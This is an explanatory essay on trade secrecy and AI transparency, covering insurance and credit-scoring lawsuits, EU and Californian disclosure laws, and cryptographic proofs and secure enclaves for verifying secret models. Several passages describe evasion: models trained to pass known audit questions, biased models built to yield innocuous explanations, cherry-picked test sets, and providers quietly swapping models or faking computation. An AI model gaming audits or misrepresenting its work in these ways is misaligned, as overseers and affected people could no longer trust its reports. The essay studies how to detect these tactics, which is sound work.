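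A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the tool went into use, but the timing doesn't prove that the tool caused the increase.

The lawsuit alleges that at most one in 500 denials was appealed and that about nine in ten of those appeals succeeded. For every 100,000 denials, that would mean at most 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800 denials, which could all have been correct or all wrong, so these figures alone are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%.

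UnitedHealth could have narrowed that range cheaply by having independent doctors review a random sample of 400 denials. That would have been enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points.

None of the three reasons for secrecy would have justified withholding the results of such a review. A patient can't change her age or her broken hip to influence the tool, a competitor can't rebuild the tool from its error rate, and a criminal would have no use for that rate. An insurer also has a conflict of interest, because it saves money when it ends coverage early, whether or not the decision was right.

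In February 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) opposed the plaintiffs' request for internal documents. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on 9 March in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Becker's reports that the plaintiffs got all or part of what they wanted in six of seven categories.

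According to Cofone, UnitedHealth had to produce policies, training materials, employees' performance records and documents about its internal AI review board. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs could seek evidence on whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement. The order did not decide whether UnitedHealth had wrongly denied anyone care. It also did not require the company to publish its source code, since the documents went only to the plaintiffs and under conditions.

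Cofone infers that UnitedHealth resisted disclosure because it would have revealed what the system was doing. That may be true, but the discovery order doesn't establish it, and any company facing a large lawsuit has ordinary reasons to resist a broad request. The request in this case covered tens of thousands of documents from almost a decade, according to Hilton in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

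The case was still far from a decision that summer. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for asking to sue on behalf of all affected patients. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

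The plaintiffs waited more than two years for an order to produce the documents. Cofone and Strandburg's procedure would have required UnitedHealth to disclose its denial rates and an estimate of its errors as a condition of using the tool. A doubling of denials, or a reversal rate near 90%, would have given a regulator grounds to demand an explanation while patients could still benefit from one.

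## Laws that require disclosure, and their treatment of trade secrets

A disclosure law, unlike the lawsuit over nH Predict, places a duty on the company before any dispute begins. The main European and American disclosure laws, excluding those that require an outside audit, differ in what the company must disclose, who receives it, and who rules on the company's objection that the information is a trade secret.

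| Law | What the company discloses | Who receives it | Who decides if the company claims secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (EU) | How an automated decision used a person's data | That person | A data protection authority or a court |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The main reasons for refusing credit | The applicant | Nobody, because there is no exception for secrets |
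| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Detailed technical documentation | Regulators | Regulators may see the secret but must protect it |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | A summary of the training data | The public | The European Commission, whose template sets the level of detail |
| AB 2013 (California) | A summary of the training data | The public | A court, if the dispute gets that far |

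### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK that information. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

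It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. It had also given her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The score was hard to reconcile with an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

An Austrian federal court ruled for CK in October 2019, finding that Dun & Bradstreet had neither explained the score adequately nor justified its refusal to do so. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although it had told CK nothing new. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the ruling in CK's favour.

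The Vienna court had already appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in her score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

She would also have received scores that the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers, to check the company's explanation. For a lender that uses a scoring card, the expert's list amounts to the whole card.

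The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can tell which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this standard, because she could not readily understand it. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions without knowing the reasons for them.

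It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual. For example, the lender could tell its applicant that she would have qualified if she had missed only two payments.

The Court also held that a company must explain its model even if the model is complicated. A lender that uses a large neural network therefore has the same duty as one that uses a scorecard. The words "actually applied" make that duty harder to meet with LIME or SHAP than with a counterfactual, because the lender can check a counterfactual.

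### Who judges the secret in Europe

As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a national law can't decide in advance what must be weighed case by case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

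This takes the decision away from the company, which has the most to gain from silence. It also does the company little harm if its claim is sound, because the authority's staff owe a duty of professional secrecy and the formula stays hidden from competitors. It also gives the authority a chance to catch a false explanation. If the company had described a different calculation from the one it used, CK could not have discovered this from "equal weight" alone, but someone who saw the real calculation could.

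The ruling gives the authority little guidance on how much weight a trade secret deserves, and it covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had interpreted that condition broadly, holding that an agency's score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But an applicant whose loan officer seriously weighs the score against other facts may have no claim under this rule.

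### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The stated reasons must be specific and must be the main reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant did not reach the minimum score, or citing internal policies, is not enough.

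The rule is wider than the European right in that it covers decisions by people as well as by software, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on the model's recommendation. But it is narrower in what the lender must explain. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender could give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's residence was too short or how long would have been enough.

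The commentary also allows more than one way of picking the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with everyone who applied. The choice can change the answer. In the lender's two-input formula, her missed payments added 1.2 to her score and her debts 1.0. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| Comparison group | Missed payments, average | Debts, average | Her excess for missed payments | Her excess for debts | Main reason |
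|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just qualified | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Debts |
| All applicants | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Missed payments |

The letter can list both factors when a model uses only two. But the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so if a model uses thirty factors, the comparison group may determine which four the applicant sees. SHAP has the same problem.

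The requirement to give specific and accurate reasons has no exception for trade secrets. Lenders hardly need one, because a competitor can learn almost nothing from a list of four factors without weights or thresholds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers Regulation B, said in 2022 guidance that complexity does not excuse lenders from the requirement either. An agency can easily withdraw guidance, but this requirement comes from the regulation and its commentary.

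To satisfy both systems, a lender could give the American reasons and add a European counterfactual to each. The applicant would learn which factors counted against her and how much she would have to change each one.

### What the AI Act gives to regulators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly requires documents about AI systems rather than explanations of individual decisions. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most software for judging people's creditworthiness. The company that develops such a system must write technical documentation covering the system's design, training data, testing, and accuracy for the groups it is intended to be used on. Organisations that use the system get instructions that include its accuracy and known risks, and the public gets a short entry in a database.

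Regulators can demand the full documentation and the training data. They can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other kinds of testing have proved insufficient. A confidentiality clause requires them to ask only for what is strictly necessary and to protect trade secrets, so they can't freely publish what they learn. A developer still can't refuse a request just by calling the information secret.

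These rules do not help loan applicants yet, because the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026, have been postponed. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

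The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automatic, so the right would cover the applicant whose loan officer weighed the score against other facts. But the right depends on the high-risk category, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

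### Whether explanation displaces disclosure

Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada argue in *Reclaiming Transparency* (2023) that explanation can displace disclosure. If lawmakers treat opacity as a technical problem, they will ask companies to explain their systems but leave in place the secrecy that companies have chosen. The company writes the explanation itself and keeps private the design documents, test results and data that would let outsiders form their own view.

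A company might quote the Court's statement in Dun & Bradstreet that a formula is not an adequate explanation as a reason never to show anyone the formula. That would be a misreading, since the Court never said that a company may withhold the formula from an authority. But an applicant who received a neat counterfactual would probably have no reason to ask for more, and nobody else would see the model.

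Their concern is weaker where a regulator can obtain the documents, as under the AI Act, but it remains strong for journalists, researchers and rival experts, who get neither the documents nor the explanations. Disclosure can't simply replace explanation, though. CK would have gained little from a formula she couldn't follow, and the Court was right to want something she could use. Her case called for giving her a short explanation and giving the full calculation to someone able to check it.

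### Training-data summaries in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the foundation models behind chatbots. Their developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

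The European Commission's template for summaries of training data is a compromise between the interests of copyright holders and developers. For material scraped from the web, a developer must name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them, with a lower requirement for small companies. A newspaper could therefore learn that a model had trained on its site, but the list might omit an illustrator's small website.

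These duties began in August 2025 for new models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) describes a Mozilla-supported assessment of the five summaries the researchers had found. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. Swiss AI's summary for its Apertus model received top marks throughout, and Hugging Face's for SmolLM also clearly met the Act's standard.

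They found no summary from leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, far less than the template requires.

Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that well-funded companies could do what small teams had managed. That is hard to dispute as far as staff time goes, but the argument is weaker on competition and lawsuits. A developer that gives its model away and is proud of its data has less to lose by listing the sources, and lawsuits pose a greater threat to a company with billions in revenue.

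The leading companies may also have been waiting for enforcement. The Commission could not penalise them when Blankvoort and colleagues wrote, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary for one of those isn't yet a breach.

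Some of these companies disclosed more in California. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had published summaries under the state's new law by January. The Californian law is vaguer about how much detail it requires, and the state could enforce it from the first day. Either difference might explain why a company would publish in one place and not the other.

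### AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, so it doesn't cover an ordinary credit model. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its training data online. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022.

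The summary must cover twelve topics. Most describe the datasets, including who owns them, how large they are and what they contain. Others concern the data's legal status, including whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information and whether the developer paid for them. The rest cover dates, data cleaning, and the use of synthetic data, which AI or other software generates. The list doesn't include overlap between the training data and the tests that developers use to advertise their models, the item that all 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index failed to disclose adequately.

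The law makes no exception for trade secrets and sets no penalties of its own. It would likely be enforced through California's general unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, it said, gave away no secrets. It asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. A company that wants one must show, among other things, that it will probably win.

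In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so developers spend heavily on finding sources that their rivals don't use. It said a public summary would give those rivals a "roadmap", and that consumers care how a model performs but have little interest in technical details about its data.

### The property claim

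The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. xAI argued in two ways that AB 2013 violates this rule. The stronger claim was that the law takes its secrets outright, as if the state had seized land for a road. Hattingh knows of no one who has won that argument about a trade secret. He also thinks xAI would struggle to show that a high-level summary contains a trade secret. For example, a company with a new method of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how.

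The weaker form of xAI's argument was that the law interferes with its property so severely that it amounts to a taking. A court would weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it. xAI said it had no warning of such a rule. Hattingh replies that states have long required companies to disclose facts about products, from cleaning chemicals to cookware, and that there was no settled tradition of keeping summaries of AI training data secret for anyone to rely on.

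He grants xAI two points. First, California can argue that disclosure is merely a condition of selling there, but that argument is weaker for models released before the law existed, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the California market. Second, disclosure to a regulator might satisfy some of the public's interest with less harm to the company.

Federal district judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. But a company has to identify its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, and xAI had mostly described the industry. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets,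 and it did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way.

American courts can allow companies to file details of trade secrets under seal, so xAI could have given the judge evidence about its secrets without revealing them to competitors. The ruling does not prevent xAI from doing so later.

### The speech claim

xAI also argued that AB 2013 forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. How hard that is for the state to answer depends largely on which of three tests the court applies:

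| Test | What the law must satisfy | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The district court |
| The *Zauderer* test | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, and the duty is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | Groups supporting California |

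Bernal chose the middle test because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than political speech. The summaries give people information about a product they may use. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical purposes. He said it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use such information.

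He was less sure that the law went no further than necessary. Evidence later in the case might show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that California could have achieved its aim with a narrower rule. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim but had not shown that it probably would.

The company's third claim was that the law is too vague to obey, because it does not define "dataset" and its list of twelve topics is open-ended. Bernal observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty, and that a list can give fair guidance without being complete. He left some questions open, such as whether "training" data and "development" data mean the same thing.

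### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Supporters of California filed briefs in July 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label and urged the court to apply the *Zauderer* test. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief by the institute that also favours a relaxed standard for laws requiring accurate information about commercial products.

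The judges heard the case on 18 November and appeared sceptical of xAI's position. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that they cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The appeals court had published no decision by 28 November. The district court had paused its own proceedings, but developers still had to comply with the law.

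The appeal concerns only the injunction, so a win for California would not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a broad ruling could nullify other transparency laws across the country. The greatest danger to those laws would be a ruling that applies strict scrutiny, because few laws survive it.

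### Vague summaries and unproven secrets

In the xAI case, California has to argue that the required summaries are detailed enough to help the public but too general to reveal a secret, while xAI has to argue that they are useless to consumers but valuable to its rivals. Both positions are awkward to defend, but neither is contradictory, since a rival's engineers can draw conclusions that an ordinary user can't, and some facts matter to users without helping rivals. Both depend on how much detail AB 2013 requires, which the law leaves largely unsettled.

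The published summaries are broad. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the start of collection as around 2018. xAI's summary also lists broad categories, including public internet data. Popular AI points out that an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on one of her drawings may get a source and a range of dates to check, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

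Some topics survive a brief answer better than others:

| Topic | A possible brief answer | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | "Publicly available internet data" | Almost nothing |
| Copyright | "Some datasets include protected material" | That the issue exists, but not whose work it affects |
| Personal information | "Yes" | Whether to worry about privacy, but not whose data are involved |
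| Dates of collection | "2018 to June 2025" | Which recent events the data can't cover |
| Synthetic data | "Yes" | That software produced some of the data, but not how much |

A rival would learn little from any of these answers. If California requires nothing more, xAI's claim that the law destroys its secrets is very weak, and so is the claim that the law lets people compare models. If California does require named sources, the summaries are much more useful and xAI's objection is more plausible, though xAI would then have to show that its list is valuable because nobody else has it.

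Neither Dun & Bradstreet nor xAI had done that kind of work when a court examined its claim. The Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given adequate reasons for withholding information, and Bernal found that xAI had relied on generalities. These cases show that a company can withhold information for a long time by making a secrecy claim it hasn't proved. Two cases can't show how often such claims are unfounded, and a company with a strong claim may well persuade a regulator and never appear in a judgment.

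Other American laws give companies even more freedom to withhold information. Hattingh mentions California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but exempt trade secrets. Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. This preserves the evidence, but nobody will look at it unless someone suspects a problem.

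The European rule on individual decisions is stricter, because the company has to show the alleged secret to an authority that can reject the claim. AB 2013 has no such requirement. A developer that believes full disclosure would expose a secret can publish a vague statement, as xAI did the day after it sued, and wait to see whether the state objects.

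## Proving facts about a model that stays secret

A company that keeps its model secret can ask outsiders to trust its claims, or it can show the model in confidence to an authority with the staff to examine it. It can also use cryptography to attach a proof to each claim, which anyone can check on an ordinary computer without seeing the model. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, for example, told CK that it weighted certain facts about her equally. It could have proved this without revealing the weights.

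### A fingerprint of the weights

The company first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights, to fix which model its claims are about. It could calculate the string with a hash function, a program that turns any file into a string of, say, 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string, so the company can't later substitute other weights and pretend they were the original ones. Cryptographers call this property binding.

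The commitment must also be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the weights from it. A plain hash would not hide the lender's two-input formula. If each weight has one decimal place and lies between 0 and 9.9, there are only 10,000 possible pairs, and a rival could hash all of them in a second and look for the match. The lender therefore appends a long random number to the weights before hashing, and keeps that number secret too.

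### From a calculation to a proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the lender wants to prove that its committed formula refuses the applicant. Both sides know that she has missed three payments and has debts equal to 50% of her income. Only the lender knows the weights, w₁ and w₂. The lender counts in hundredths to avoid decimals, so w₁ is 40, w₂ is 2, and anyone who scores above 200 is refused.

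1. The lender breaks the calculation into small equations: a = w₁ × 3, b = w₂ × 50, s = a + b, and s = 201 + r, where r must be a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Further equations state that the weights and the secret random number hash to the published fingerprint.
2. It fills in the secret values, which are a = 120, b = 100, s = 220 and r = 19. If her score had been 200 or less, no permitted value of r would have worked.
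3. It converts the equations into a claim that two long polynomials are identical. If even one equation is false, the polynomials differ.
4. It commits to the polynomials, and a random number then determines the point at which to compare them. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. With 2^124 points to choose from, a false claim would pass less than once in 10^31 attempts.
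5. It mixes in random values, so that the numbers it opens for the comparison reveal nothing about the weights.
6. The applicant's computer takes the fingerprint, her record, the decision and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

Neural networks need many more equations of the same sort. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) lay out all the values in a grid and use only three kinds of rule: two cells must be equal, some cells must match an entry in a fixed table, or the cells in a row must satisfy a polynomial equation. The tables handle operations such as exponentials, which are hard to write as short equations.

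These systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so they treat two numbers with the same remainder as equal. If the prime were only 101, the scores 220 and 18 would both leave a remainder of 18, and a lender could pass one off as the other. The designer has to add limits, like the one on r, to prevent this.

In the example, only the refusal becomes public and the score stays secret. This matters because a zero-knowledge proof can't protect what the lender chooses to publish, and exact scores for two applicants would be enough to work out both weights.

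### The same model for every applicant

The applicant may suspect that the lender scored her with a harsher model than it uses for other people. To let her check, the lender puts one fingerprint of its model in a public register before it makes any decisions, and sends each applicant a proof that refers to it. If her proof and her neighbour's both pass, the same weights produced both decisions. Without the register, the lender could give each of them a different fingerprint. She can also see which record the proof used, and dispute it if she missed only two payments.

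The proof shows only that the committed model refuses someone with her record. The lender might have used another model for her actual decision, but if the committed one gives the same answer, she is no worse off.

The lender can give each decision at once and prove it later, or only when somebody challenges it, as South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Random challenges would also protect applicants who never challenge a decision themselves. If 5% of the lender's decisions differed from those of the committed model, a regulator who challenged 100 at random would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of catching at least one.

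Scoring everyone with the same model doesn't guarantee fair treatment. A formula that adds half a point for living in one applicant's postcode would apply to everyone and still single her out. With a simple formula, the lender could also rule this out by proving that the weight on postcode is zero, but a large network that takes in free text has no single weight to check.

### Proving that an explanation followed the rules

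The lender could also use a proof to show that it did not pick a convenient explanation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that refuses a loan and would rather send an explanation the customer can't contest. The bank might explain a different model from the one that made the decision, or choose settings for the explanation method that make a discriminatory decision look harmless. Under the proposed system, the bank commits to its model's weights in advance, and the settings of the explanation method, LIME, are either public or committed too. The bank then proves that it ran LIME correctly.

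A bank that controlled the random variations in LIME could choose ones that suited it, so in ExpProof the bank commits to one random number, the customer sends another, and the sum determines the variations. The bank also proves that its simple model is close to the best-fitting one, without having to prove every step of LIME's search. To do this, it supplies a lower limit on the error any simple model could achieve and shows that its own model's error is barely above that limit.

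Yadav and colleagues tested this on three standard datasets, two of them about credit, using neural networks with two layers of 16 neurons each. A proof took at most about a minute and a half to generate on a 64-processor server and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for a nearby record with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes.

These models are small, though many lenders also use small ones. The greater weakness is LIME, because a valid proof could accompany the LIME coefficients that exaggerated what the applicant would gain by fixing both her problems. The bank could also follow the stated method exactly and still mislead her, because, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, it could train a biased model to produce innocuous explanations.

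### Proving error rates and audit results

A lender can prove how often its model is wrong by proving the model's output for every record in a test set. South and colleagues built a general tool for this. The table gives the time for a single output.

| Model | Number of weights | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
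| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |

At that speed, a lender with a small random forest could prove its results on 10,000 past loans in about eight hours. It could publish all the individual proofs, which would let outsiders calculate error rates for any group they could identify in the data. But the outputs might also help a rival train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the lender could produce a further proof that combines the results and reveals only the final figure.

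Neither version shows that the test was good. The lender could try ten sets of past loans and publish the proof for the set on which its model did best. South and colleagues concede that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A regulator could prevent this cherry-picking by choosing the test records after the lender has committed to its weights.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extend proofs to training. In their system, ZkAudit, the company commits to its training data as well as its weights and proves each step that led from one to the other. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on the data and weights, and receive the answer with a proof attached. Their cost estimates, based on cloud prices, vary widely:

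- About $10 to check whether a film recommender pushes an item down its rankings.
- $108 to check whether any of about 1,000 training photographs resembles a copyright holder's work.
- $8,456 to train the recommender twice and measure how a change would affect its recommendations.

ZkAudit would let an illustrator learn whether a model was trained on her drawing without seeing the rest of the data, which California's AB 2013 doesn't guarantee. The answer would depend on how the audit defined resemblance. The system also reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect data falsified before the company committed to it.

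These were small recommenders and image classifiers. For the largest models, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that rules based on the computing power used in training depend on companies' own reports, because there is no technical way to verify them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a substitute that requires less computation. It skips the training steps and proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. This can confirm how well a company trained its model, but not which data it used.

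### Language models

Proofs for language models have become much faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, *VerInf*, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that handles the same model. *Maverick* (2026), which describes an unrelated method, gives FlashProve's time as 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt. In batches, the average falls to about nine seconds per request.

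Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's other time and data requirements. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. By default, a proof covers only the token that follows the text, though there is an option to check every token of a reply.

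Proofs can cover more tokens when the model is smaller. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Sable covers the whole reply, including the model's random choices between likely words. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. General-purpose tools are still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens on versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

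FlashProve and Sable both prove facts about a whole-number copy of the model. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the hardware or with how many requests the computer handles at once, whereas a proof needs exact whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight model picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's top choices, and none matched at every token. A provider would have to serve customers the whole-number version or accept a looser check.

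*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking a random sample of the original model's calculations, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could fake just under half of the work every time without being caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth would raise the number of checks from 315 to 2,073. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its full proof for a private model has been shown only on a model with 0.6 billion weights. The idea is still promising, because a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model would usually fake nearly all of the work.

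### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read or alter the program inside. The chip can sign a statement of which program it loaded, a process called attestation, using a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The lender then doesn't need to prove the arithmetic, because the chip certifies that an agreed program did it.

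Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety test that works this way:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. An enclave starts up and attests to its own software, and both the auditor and the company check the attestation.
3. The company sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test. Neither can see what the other sent.
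4. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result, with hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
5. Customers can later use the model inside an enclave that refuses to load any model with a different hash.

Keeping the questions from the company helps because a company that knows them can train its model to pass. The last step also links the test result to the model customers use, but only for customers who reach it through such an enclave.

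The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same type of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics chip. The prototype cost 48 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip, which isn't dramatically better than FlashProve's 72 to 94 times. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips that support enclaves to cut the overhead to about five times. If they are right, enclaves would be far cheaper than zero-knowledge proofs for large models.

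In exchange, everyone has to trust the hardware maker, which for the prototype was Amazon. A flaw in the chip or its firmware could expose the model or allow a false attestation, and researchers have found several such flaws. Running the test on two makers' enclaves would make a false result less likely but would give a thief two places to steal the model. The arrangement is also awkward for a company that makes its own chips, because it would be vouching for itself.

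*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same idea to decisions about people. An applicant or an appeal board would receive an attestation of how the system assessed a proposal. Anthropic has announced joint research in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, but the stated aim is to protect the company's model weights and users' data, not to open a model to outside checks.

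*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which nobody wants to trust a hardware maker, and enclaves when people are willing to trust one. Proofs about a small model take little computation, so a lender that uses one has little reason to ask applicants to trust a chip.

### Why a firm would bother

If fear of copying were the main reason for secrecy, companies should welcome a way to prove their error rates without exposing their weights. So far they have shown little sign of doing so. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports, citing TechCrunch, that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use FlashProve in its services.

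Cost is a fair reason not to prove every request to the largest language models, but proving a sample would be much cheaper. Proving one request in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to the graphics-chip time for processing prompts. A lender with a small model has a weaker case for citing cost. At a minute and a half each, proofs for 100,000 explanations a year would take 2,500 hours of server time, or $7,500 if the server rents for $3 an hour.

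Incentives are a larger obstacle. A provider can save money by quietly switching customers to a smaller model, and a proof would prevent that. Proofs also have the same weakness as other voluntary disclosures, since many customers can't judge what a proof covers and the loan applicant isn't the vendor's customer. A company that uses trade secrecy as an excuse would also lose that excuse, because it could no longer claim that answering a question would expose its weights.

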